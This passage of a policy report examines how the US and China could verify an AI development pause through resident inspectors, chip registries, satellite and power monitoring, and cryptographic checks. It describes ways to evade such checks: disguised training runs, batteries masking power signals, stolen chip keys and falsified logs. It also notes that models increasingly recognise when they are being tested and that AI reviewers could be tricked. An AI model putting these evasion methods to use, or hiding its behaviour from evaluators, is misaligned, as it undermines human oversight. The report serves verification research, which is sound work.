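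MIRI's researchers doubt that this would be safe. An AI capable of solving the hardest alignment problems might already be too capable to trust, and a weaker one might not solve them in time. They would rather keep the halt until alignment research has a record of several years of success and experts agree that its methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under international monitoring. They leave the exact conditions open.

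Critics say this is not an exit plan. Its defenders answer that the governing council could relax the limits once developers had produced convincing evidence of safety, and that people who know more by then should decide what counts as convincing. But if the council began approving stronger models one by one, it would be running something close to Plan A. Plan A's exit is not guaranteed either, because its mid-2030s halt could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

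The two camps have moved somewhat closer. *Executive summary* quotes the Plan A team as saying that the best versions of Plan S accept that the deal will end. These versions would stop frontier development first and resume it after the world had spent several years planning. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a Plan A author wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long a deal can survive and whether near-human AI would help with safety or add to the danger.

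Leaving MIRI's agreement early would be very hard. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable all its large chip clusters, and the other parties could still use force as a last resort if it started building superintelligence. A first-phase pause with an expiry clause would let both countries resume on a known date with their chips intact, which makes it much easier to sign. But the two governments would have only a few months to decide whether to extend the halt, adopt something like Plan A's shared ceiling, or go back to the race.

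## Placing inspectors inside AI companies

Both comprehensive plans would eventually rely on monitoring equipment that engineers are still developing. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes those engineers as a small group. Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't have to wait for the equipment. Under their proposal, whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's frontier AI companies, with read-only access to the companies' records.

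### What the inspectors would get

The inspectors would work beside employees in offices and data centers, where they could examine the hardware and question staff. They could also read the companies' code, work logs, internal messages and compute telemetry, the automatic record of what the chips are doing. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security but could not change anything.

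According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments and of the jobs they run on their chips. No team of inspectors could read all these records, so AI agents would search them and pass suspicious items to a person. The agents could be the company's own or come from outside, but the company's own seem a poor choice because the company under inspection trained them.

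Resident inspectors are common in other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but these inspectors work for the plant's own government. Choussat and Khoja also point to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads, though they did not read the weapon designers' correspondence.

### What a violation would look like

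A ban on new large training runs would be the easiest commitment to check. Such a run uses so many chips for so long that it should appear in the job logs, the telemetry and the power readings. An inspector would start with the largest jobs and ask what each was for. Signs of a violation would include a large block of chips running for weeks on a job that customer traffic didn't explain, or a new set of weights that the company had not declared.

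The inspector would also have to account for the rest of the company's chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on this, even limits that don't mention computing power, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He wants companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors to check the figures.

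From outside the building, post-training a model can look like running it for customers. An inspector inside can read the code and see whether a job is changing the model's weights. If the pause banned all post-training of frontier models, any such change to one would be a violation. Choussat and Khoja would permit some kinds of post-training, such as training a model to resist misuse or to help with medical research. The inspector would then have to check which abilities the training data targeted and test the model before and after training. A company would be in violation if a run it had labeled as safety training made the model much better at coding.

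That judgment would often be disputed. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. An unexpected gain would therefore justify an investigation but prove nothing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors generally face the same difficulty, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. For a pause of a few months, a complete ban on the post-training of frontier models would be easier to check, though it would also stop some useful safety work.

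Limits on automated AI research would be even harder to check, since companies use their own models internally for many innocent purposes. Inspectors would look at how much computing power went to internal use, how long agents worked without a person, and what they worked on. Choussat and Khoja would cap the hours agents work without a person and forbid AI systems to start training runs or approve releases. Signs of a violation might include agents spending days on new training methods, or a training run that, according to the job log, an AI system launched by itself.

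Scher suggests using classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to scan everything users ask of a model and everything it produces. Many companies already run them to catch prohibited uses. He thinks companies could fairly easily make them catch AI research too, but that it would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the scan covered every use.

### Why research is harder to check than a training run

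Scher, who also led the drafting of MIRI's agreement, asks in the June 2026 paper how governments could verify a ban on AI research. He does not say which research they should ban. He lists 28 methods in four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks.

| What the methods target | Number | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Spying on known high-risk organizations and people |
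| Declared organizations | 12 | Code review by AI | Resident auditors |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Scanning what models are asked and what they produce |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Preventing such AI from spreading |

Whole-lab inspection combines several methods from the second group, including resident auditors, monitoring software on employees' devices and access to records. Scher prefers code review by AI because the AI could flag code that broke the rules without showing the inspectors the rest of the code. But the inspectors would have to confirm that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

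Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and reached a similar view of methods that depend on people. They consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple, with plenty of precedent, but cannot say how well these methods would work, which depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

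Research is harder to check mainly because it can take so little computing power. Scher cites a study which found that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even MIRI's draft would let an owner keep a cluster of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

Inspectors have two advantages. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so developers have to test them again with more chips, and these larger tests are easier to notice. Also, few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. This second advantage will shrink as AI systems do more of the research, because a company can copy an AI system as often as it likes.

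Small-scale research also matters less in a short pause. A company that secretly improved its methods would have to wait until the pause ended to use them in a large run, or risk a run that inspectors were likely to see. If it waited, however, it would restart ahead of a rival that had obeyed the rules.

### How far inspectors could trust the records

Choussat and Khoja wrote their proposal partly in answer to people who think a determined government could fool any device that monitors chips. But such a government could also order the company under inspection to falsify its logs, since the company controls them.

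Inspectors on site would make falsifying records riskier, because the false records would have to match the power readings, the code and what dozens of employees said in separate interviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates on-site inspection as something governments could do now. It also describes a scheme with four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the top level, auditors look for active deception with short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and tests that destroy samples of the hardware. The scheme's creators call this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

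Two rival governments would want something close to that top level, so Choussat and Khoja's claim that inspectors could "robustly" verify detailed limits is too strong. Inspectors could probably make a large violation at a declared company very risky, which may be enough for a pause of a few months.

### The conflict between openness and security

The main objection to placing inspectors inside AI companies is that they could see much more than whether a company is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) regard this problem as the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons.

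In their model, one country promises not to build a weapon and another country monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitoring country detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. A successful effort becomes known at once. Leaving aside the cost of the effort and the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay as long as

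[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here S is the largest reward the other country can offer for compliance, which a cheating country loses if caught, and G is the gain from a successful secret effort. If S is 4 and G is 10, both invented numbers, and a secret effort has a 20% chance of success per period, the monitoring country has to detect at least 38% of unsuccessful efforts. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the required detection rate rises to 64%.

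Inspectors also can't be allowed to see too much. If the monitoring country learned enough about its rival's weaknesses from inspections, it would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is intrusive enough to deter cheating but still safe for the country being inspected. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

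Their clearest example is Iraq, which obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996. The office that concealed the programs also protected the life of Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. The naval treaties of the same period avoided the problem because spies could see battleships under construction.

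Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between inspection and secrecy to be worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work and close to other secrets. Frontier AI research fits that description well. An inspector checking whether a company had developed a new training method would have to look at its training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Even computing records could show how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which data centers do national security work, according to Daley (2026), whose essay *Proving the Negative* applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI. The same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Governments also have to worry that a rival could keep the records and learn more from them later with better AI.

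Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A government worried about spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government worry more about spying. Something like this happened in the nuclear test ban talks.

### Whether rivals can steal it all anyway

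Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies have few secrets left to protect. Employees move between companies, publish their work and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks and tamper with hardware before delivery. They argue that if a company tried to race ahead, its secrets would soon leak to its rivals.

Much of this is true. Scher, who favors a far longer halt, also doubts that companies could keep out a well-resourced state, and notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood accused China of a state-backed campaign to steal American AI technology.

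But Mahmood also put China's frontier models about seven months behind America's. If China could already steal everything useful, its models should be closer, unless chips explain the whole gap. They probably explain a good part of it, so the gap does not prove that the remaining secrets are worth much, but it does suggest that theft is slower or less complete than Choussat and Khoja imply. A spy may get a few documents without knowing whether they are current, whereas an inspector could read the latest code, ask the engineers what it does and see which experiments failed.

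The leak would also be uneven, because the American companies are ahead and Chinese inspectors would have more to learn than American ones. Many Americans would accept a pause only as a way to keep their lead, but the pause could shrink it. That might make the scheme more attractive to Beijing, but it would be very hard to get the scheme through Congress.

China would have other reasons for caution. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more, because outsiders already know less about it. American inspectors reading a Chinese company's messages might learn about its dealings with the government. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), a report in the state-backed Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see American calls to slow down as a way to contain China. These experts would probably see American inspectors the same way.

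The reply about theft is weakest for military work and model weights. Past leaks of commercial secrets would not persuade either government to open its classified projects to its rival. Weights are easier to protect. They are not among the records that Choussat and Khoja list, and inspectors could test a model on the company's own machines without copying it. Even so, each inspector working in the building would be another person the company had to guard against.

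### Narrower versions

The two countries could have a neutral body carry out the inspections, so that neither would send its own people into the other's companies. Daley imagines a jointly run technical secretariat that would receive a narrow set of records, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for access to a site only if something looked wrong. Its findings would be harder to dismiss as political than those of either country's own inspectors.

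However, precedent favors having the two countries inspect each other. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an international body in about 47% of cases. A new body would also take time to set up, and a six-month pause would leave little time for that.

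Another version would let inspectors read records only on site, on the company's machines, and take out only a finding on compliance. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. American officials first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Coe and Vaynman describe the solution, a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

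No such sensor exists for AI yet. Daley wants the company to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but he says it is conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state. Inspectors would also remember what they had read.

A third option is to inspect only a few companies, perhaps the three or four in each country most able to train a frontier model. This would expose fewer secrets and need fewer people. But the companies left out would be an obvious place to do forbidden work, so the list would also have to include any company that rented large numbers of chips from a cloud provider. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, which would let inspectors into the new ones at less risk but would not help with existing data centers that mix AI and military work.

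The governments could also ask inspectors to check less. To verify a complete halt to large training runs, inspectors would need computing records, access to data centers and interviews with staff, but usually not research code or private messages. Small experiments and much automated research would go unchecked. This is probably the best compromise for a first-phase pause, because inspectors can check a halt to large training runs more reliably than the other commitments, and can do so without seeing most of the companies' trade secrets.

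### How soon inspections could start

Choussat and Khoja think a government could set up whole-lab inspection quickly at home after a political shock. Sending inspectors to a rival's companies would take longer because each government would have to change or suspend rules that keep foreigners away from its technology. In 2026, according to the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, an American order made it illegal for any foreigner to use one of Anthropic's models, even inside the United States. The order presumably covered some of the company's own staff. A Chinese inspector would need an explicit exemption from such an order.

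Recruiting inspectors could take longer than the legal work. Placing ten inspectors at each of about two dozen frontier organizations would take about 240 people, more than twice as many as *The Scramble* estimates work in all of AI verification today. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could borrow engineers from their own AI companies for a few months, but those engineers would be inspecting their employers' competitors, which is the worst arrangement for protecting trade secrets.

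Even the 2013 freeze on Iran's nuclear program took eight weeks to prepare. A basic scheme at a handful of AI companies might take two or three months, and full access to code and messages at every frontier company would probably take longer to arrange than a six-month pause would last. Governments could shorten the delay by starting before they had a deal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons from nuclear agreements for AI, recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Each country could begin by placing its own inspectors in its own companies, and the two countries could agree on a common format for the records.

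### Projects outside the declared companies

The inspectors would see only the companies that each government had declared. A secret state project with its own data center would leave no trace in those companies' logs. Scher considers this the hardest problem in verifying research limits, and expects it to get worse. Today a hidden project needs both chips and some of the few people who can do frontier research, but once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only chips.

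Inspectors inside the declared companies could still find some clues to hidden projects. If a hidden project had too few chips for a large training run, it might try to use a declared data center, where inspectors could notice an unpublished training method. They could also ask why several senior researchers had left at the same time. Scher ranks whistleblowers as the best way to find secret projects and suggests offering them rewards and asylum for their families. The US securities regulator gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Reporting a secret project of the Chinese state would be much riskier than informing on a Wall Street firm, so the two governments would also need ways to find undeclared chips without informants.

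## Counting chips and watching data centers

To find undeclared AI chips, the two governments would need to know how many exist and where they are. Much of this is ordinary work, such as reading sales records, counting machines and studying satellite photographs, and it could start now.

Shih and colleagues recommend turning policy goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, inspectors can test a claim that a certain building holds 20,000 AI chips and that none has left since March, whereas a claim that a country has halted frontier development is too vague to test. Going by the names of the paper's three approaches, oversight covers visits and counts, proof covers mathematical demonstrations of what a chip did, and infrastructure covers equipment that measures or restricts the chips. Governments could begin with oversight, while most of the rest is still in development.

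Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They made the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules cover even secret military and intelligence work. A six-month pause would be easier to verify because algorithms would have less time to improve and negotiators could exempt some secret work, though a government could use any exempt data center to cheat.

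### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, so a violator might not need a very large building. The newest chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

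*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a concentrated industry in which TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. These companies' production and sales records would show how many chips exist and who first bought them. The records would not show whether buyers later resold or smuggled the chips, or which building a chip is in.

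Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research by Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more work. Governments could probably trace more of them, since they can demand invoices and customs records.

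Washington could obtain American companies' records by law, but it would need help from Taiwan and South Korea to get much of the rest, and only Beijing could make Chinese chipmakers disclose theirs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry of owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. Chips made during the pause would be the easiest to track, because inspectors could record them as they left the factory. If the world's stock of AI chips grew to 1.7 times its initial size in six months, these new chips would make up about 40% of the total by the end of that period.

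### Declarations, counts and cameras

A declaration takes little effort and gives inspectors a list to work from, but by itself it shows only what a government is willing to admit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly warns that companies' own reports do not replace outside checks.

Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of counting every one. Each chip has a unique identifier, so they could pick entries from the declaration at random and ask to see those chips. If 5% of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 59 would include at least one missing chip with 95% probability. If only 1% were missing, they would need a sample of about 300. These sample sizes are nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000, although 1% missing from the larger site would be 1,000 chips.

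By counting chips, inspectors can confirm that the declared chips were there on the day of the visit, but they can't detect undeclared chips in another building or tell what any of the chips were computing. They need the consent of both the host government and the company, but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that preparation would take under a year, and a few large sites could be ready much sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that inspections take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

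Cameras can monitor the chips between inspections. Most large data centers already have cameras, but inspectors would probably want to install their own, pointed at the chips. Guards from both countries could also watch the gates, which has a precedent in the START nuclear treaty. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take less than two years to set up. Seals that show whether someone has opened a server would take one to five years. Cameras and seals make it hard for a government to remove chips unnoticed, though they can't prevent the removal itself.

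Exporters face a similar problem when they check whether a buyer still has its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours directed by an auditor as fairly well established and moderately effective. It rates a newer idea as more effective. The exporter picks some chips at random and asks the buyer to send them back at short notice. A buyer who had sold those chips or moved them to a secret site would struggle to produce them in time. China might resent sending chips to an American company, but it could hand them to inspectors at the data center's door.

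Switching chips off would be the easiest commitment to check. Inspectors could cut the power to part of a building and confirm with a meter that it stayed off. This would be expensive for chips that serve customers, but the parties might accept it for chips that companies had installed but not yet used. Iran made a similar commitment in 2013, when it agreed to leave its newly installed centrifuges idle.

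### What satellites can find

Satellites can photograph data centers without anyone's consent. The images can show a large data center under construction, its power lines and its cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside contain AI chips.

Cooling equipment is the best clue that a site is a large data center. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. That is an unusual amount of cooling for a building that could cover as little as 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

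In one open-source test, a program that looked for data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also would not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government disguised the site.

IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. This suggests that the agencies are not yet good at it. Harack and colleagues think that even if the agencies improve, such methods will show only the broad outlines of another country's activity, such as its investments in chips and power.

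### What electricity use can reveal

Chips need power wherever they are. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a working H100 draws about 1 kilowatt (kW) including its share of the server, and 1.6 kW with cooling. Sixteen of them would use about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes. They would also run day and night, whereas a typical business's average load is only about half its peak. Parshall examined 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW and found only six whose power use was nearly constant in a typical month.

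Utilities already find smaller loads than this. To help police find cannabis growers, Sacramento's electricity company gave them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW. In British Columbia, where growers were stealing electricity, the utility compared the power leaving its substations with the readings on customers' meters and cut annual theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of those growers' sites used 20 to 40 kW, about the same as 16 H100s.

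A careful cheat would hide the chips in a larger business. Parshall assumes the business would have to use at least five times as much electricity as the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 H100s. Fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048, and about 50 could hide 20,000. These 50 are refineries, steel mills and similar plants that regulators know well.

Inspectors could visit possible hosts at random. A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would take about 130 sites with 16 chips each, and inspectors making roughly 2,650 visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Finishing the run in six months would take about four times as many sites, so on Parshall's assumptions about 1,300 visits during a pause would be enough. Smaller runs are harder to find. A run of 10^25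 FLOP over two years would take only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year.

These estimates assume that nobody has falsified the electricity data, which is a serious limitation. Parshall considers a government looking for private violators in its own country. A government with its own secret cluster could give foreign inspectors false readings, and the study leaves out sites that are entirely off the grid. Electricity monitoring would therefore help the US and Chinese governments police their own companies more than it would help them check each other.

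Setting it up in the United States need not take long, since about 85% of commercial meters there already record use at least hourly. Utilities would have to cooperate, however, and customers may object. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued over the lists in Sacramento.

### Why governments distrust the chips' own reports

A chip could in theory report its location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometers away. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, and they might learn only roughly where the chip was.

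The chip proves its identity by signing each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer in the chip's place while the chip was used somewhere else. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is safe from a powerful state with physical access to the chip, because nobody appears to have tested these chips rigorously enough. More secure chips would take at least two years to develop.

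The two governments would also have to trust each other's designs. Each might suspect that a security feature designed by the other contained a hidden way to spy on the chip or disable it. It would be quicker to add a small security processor next to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, which is still too long for a pause that began soon.

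### Proving what a chip computed

Cryptography can let one party check another's computations without seeing their contents. According to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result and evidence that it used the right code and data. An American company could show Chinese inspectors this way that a model had passed a test, without giving them the weights.

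In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without the proof exposing a model's weights or data. This is true of a particular computation, but a pause requires evidence that no banned computation took place. Even with a perfect proof of every declared job, inspectors would still have to count the chips and account for all their working hours.

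Another method is to rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. Because the company has to hand over code and sometimes weights, this would have to happen in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak them. Harack and colleagues include such a center in their main scheme, along with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers. In August, IFP was still recommending that someone build a fully verifiable data center.

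*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid some of this mistrust. Taps on every cable in and out of a data center would record a short digital fingerprint of all the data that passed. An auditor could later ask for some of the original data, check that it matched the fingerprint, and have a secure facility examine it. The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. It has not been built yet, and the team expects that a few engineers would need several months to build a demonstration device.

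Scher and Thiergart think the most practical near-term option may be to restrict how chips communicate. Companies would divide their chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer customers' text questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together in the usual way. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

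A cap on connection speed would have to be strict to slow distributed training. Parshall finds that the cap in MIRI's draft agreement would hardly slow it except at the smallest sites. But a stricter cap could prevent companies from offering permitted services that handle images or video.

### What the current tests have found

Two British and American teams are trying to build such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that re-runs declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and taps their network connections. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods, controls the test plan, and publishes the results even when a method fails.

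*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the best recent result, from a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single H200 chip. The sensor first recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering questions. Software then flagged any current that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

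Kimpson also found that if the operator runs training during the first recording, the software may accept training as normal and later miss it. Inspectors would therefore have to control that recording and check what code was running. At the rate in this test, sensors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a stricter rule for raising alarms or would have to monitor only some of the chips.

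A single meter for a whole data center would be simpler. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for this pattern. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The most effective disguise tested escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day, but in small experiments it almost doubled the compute needed for training.

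That is a good result for such a cheap instrument, but the power readings came from a computer model rather than a real data center. Some permitted work also has a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm, and a large battery between the meter and the chips could hide the signal. A first-phase pause would be a good time to test the meter in real data centers. Until someone does, an alarm would be a reason to send an inspector but not evidence of a violation.

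### How much a hidden site could do in six months

The danger from a hidden site depends on how many chips it has and how long they run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. A pause of 180 days lasts about 15.6 million seconds. Multiplying these figures gives

training compute = number of H100s × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.6 million.

A site with 16 H100s would perform about 10^23 FLOP in that time, a tenth of the 10^24 limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. A site with 10,000 would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and pass the limit in about three days. Including cooling, the smaller site would draw 26 kW and the larger one 16 MW.

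The calculation also works in reverse. For each possible limit on training compute, the table gives the smallest number of H100s that could reach it during the pause.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed over 180 days | Power with cooling | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.26 MW | Almost certainly not |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 2.6 MW | Probably not |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 26 MW | Probably, unless someone disguised it |
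| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 260 MW | Very probably |

Using less precise arithmetic, as many developers now do, would roughly halve the number of chips needed. Splitting the work among several sites would make each site smaller but the work somewhat less efficient.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A first-phase pause does not need the lowest limit. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP almost two years ago, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly not produce a model more capable than today's best. A limit of about 10^26 FLOP would probably be low enough for a six-month pause. Only hidden sites with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more would then matter, and satellites become useful at about that size.

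Smaller sites would still pose some risk. A government that already had the weights of a strong model could post-train it on far fewer chips. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which 16 H100s could reach in the six months. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could also run many small experiments. A pause that relied on finding large sites would have to accept some post-training and experiments at smaller ones.

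Low limits are harder to police, partly because there are more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and a small cluster does not need a data center. More people could also afford to break a low limit. At 2025 prices, 160 H100s cost about $5 million, which many companies and universities could afford.

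A low limit also makes declared sites harder to monitor. If a company can exceed the limit in three days with 10,000 chips, it could do so between weekly inspections, so inspectors would have to monitor every site of that size continuously. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need about 290 days, longer than the pause. Inspectors could then concentrate on the largest data centers and on signs that smaller ones were working together.

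The table below groups possible commitments by what checking them would require. The first group covers only large sites and American chips, and the second depends on both governments admitting inspectors.

| Commitment | How to check it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable by a state alone** | | |
| Start building no new data centers above about 10 MW | Satellite images | A disguised or underground site |
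| Declare every existing data center above about 10 MW | Satellite images and other intelligence | The same, or a site that looks like a factory |
| Buy no more American AI chips | American sales and customs records | Smuggling and resale |
| **Checkable with visits** | | |
| Keep the declared number of chips at each site | Random checks of chip identifiers | Undeclared chips elsewhere |
| Move no chips in or out | Cameras, seals and guarded gates | Gaps while inspectors install the equipment |
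| Leave newly installed chips switched off | Inspection and power meters | A hidden power supply |
| Carry out no very large training run at a declared site | Inspectors with access to job records and power readings | False records or work split among sites |
| **Not yet checkable** | | |
| Use chips only to serve customers | Power sensors, network taps or re-running jobs | Methods untested at full scale |
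| Carry out no training run above 10^24 FLOP anywhere | No reliable way to find 160 hidden chips | Too many possible sites |
| Let chips report their own location | Timed signals and a private key | A stolen key or a hidden flaw in the design |

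## How long a pause could hold and what each side would want for it

A government can tolerate imperfect monitoring if it would still have time to react after catching the other side cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the time left to react and finds that it shrinks as a pause goes on, even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips. The main example is a 36-month pause, but the results are also relevant to a six-month pause.

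### How the two countries advance

Compute grows exponentially in the model:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt)

K₀ is the initial stock of compute and t is time in months. Gan sets g at about 0.116, so compute doubles every six months. That may be a little fast. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it doubled about every seven and a half months.

Capability, F, runs from 0, for AI that can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

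dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K(t))

where x is the share of compute that goes to building stronger models and φ(F) is the productivity of that research. Because of the square root, a country needs four times the compute to double its pace. Productivity rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1, since better models do more of the research. At full speed, the leading country gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months and covers the second half of the distance in the last three.

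The other country, the follower, starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The follower's own research speeds up with compute and capability, as the leader's does, but is much slower. The second term is diffusion, which is everything the follower picks up from the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and can steal American algorithms. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

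Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would therefore need more than six months to make up its six-month lag. With a constant pace of own research, a, and an initial gap, G₀, the time needed is

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

In the full model, where the follower's research speeds up, Gan puts the catch-up time at 12 months. That figure and the six-month lag are judgments taken from Lifland and colleagues, and the 81% is derived from them, not measured.

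### The response window

During a pause that both countries obey, the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower draws level. The time it has for this is the response window:
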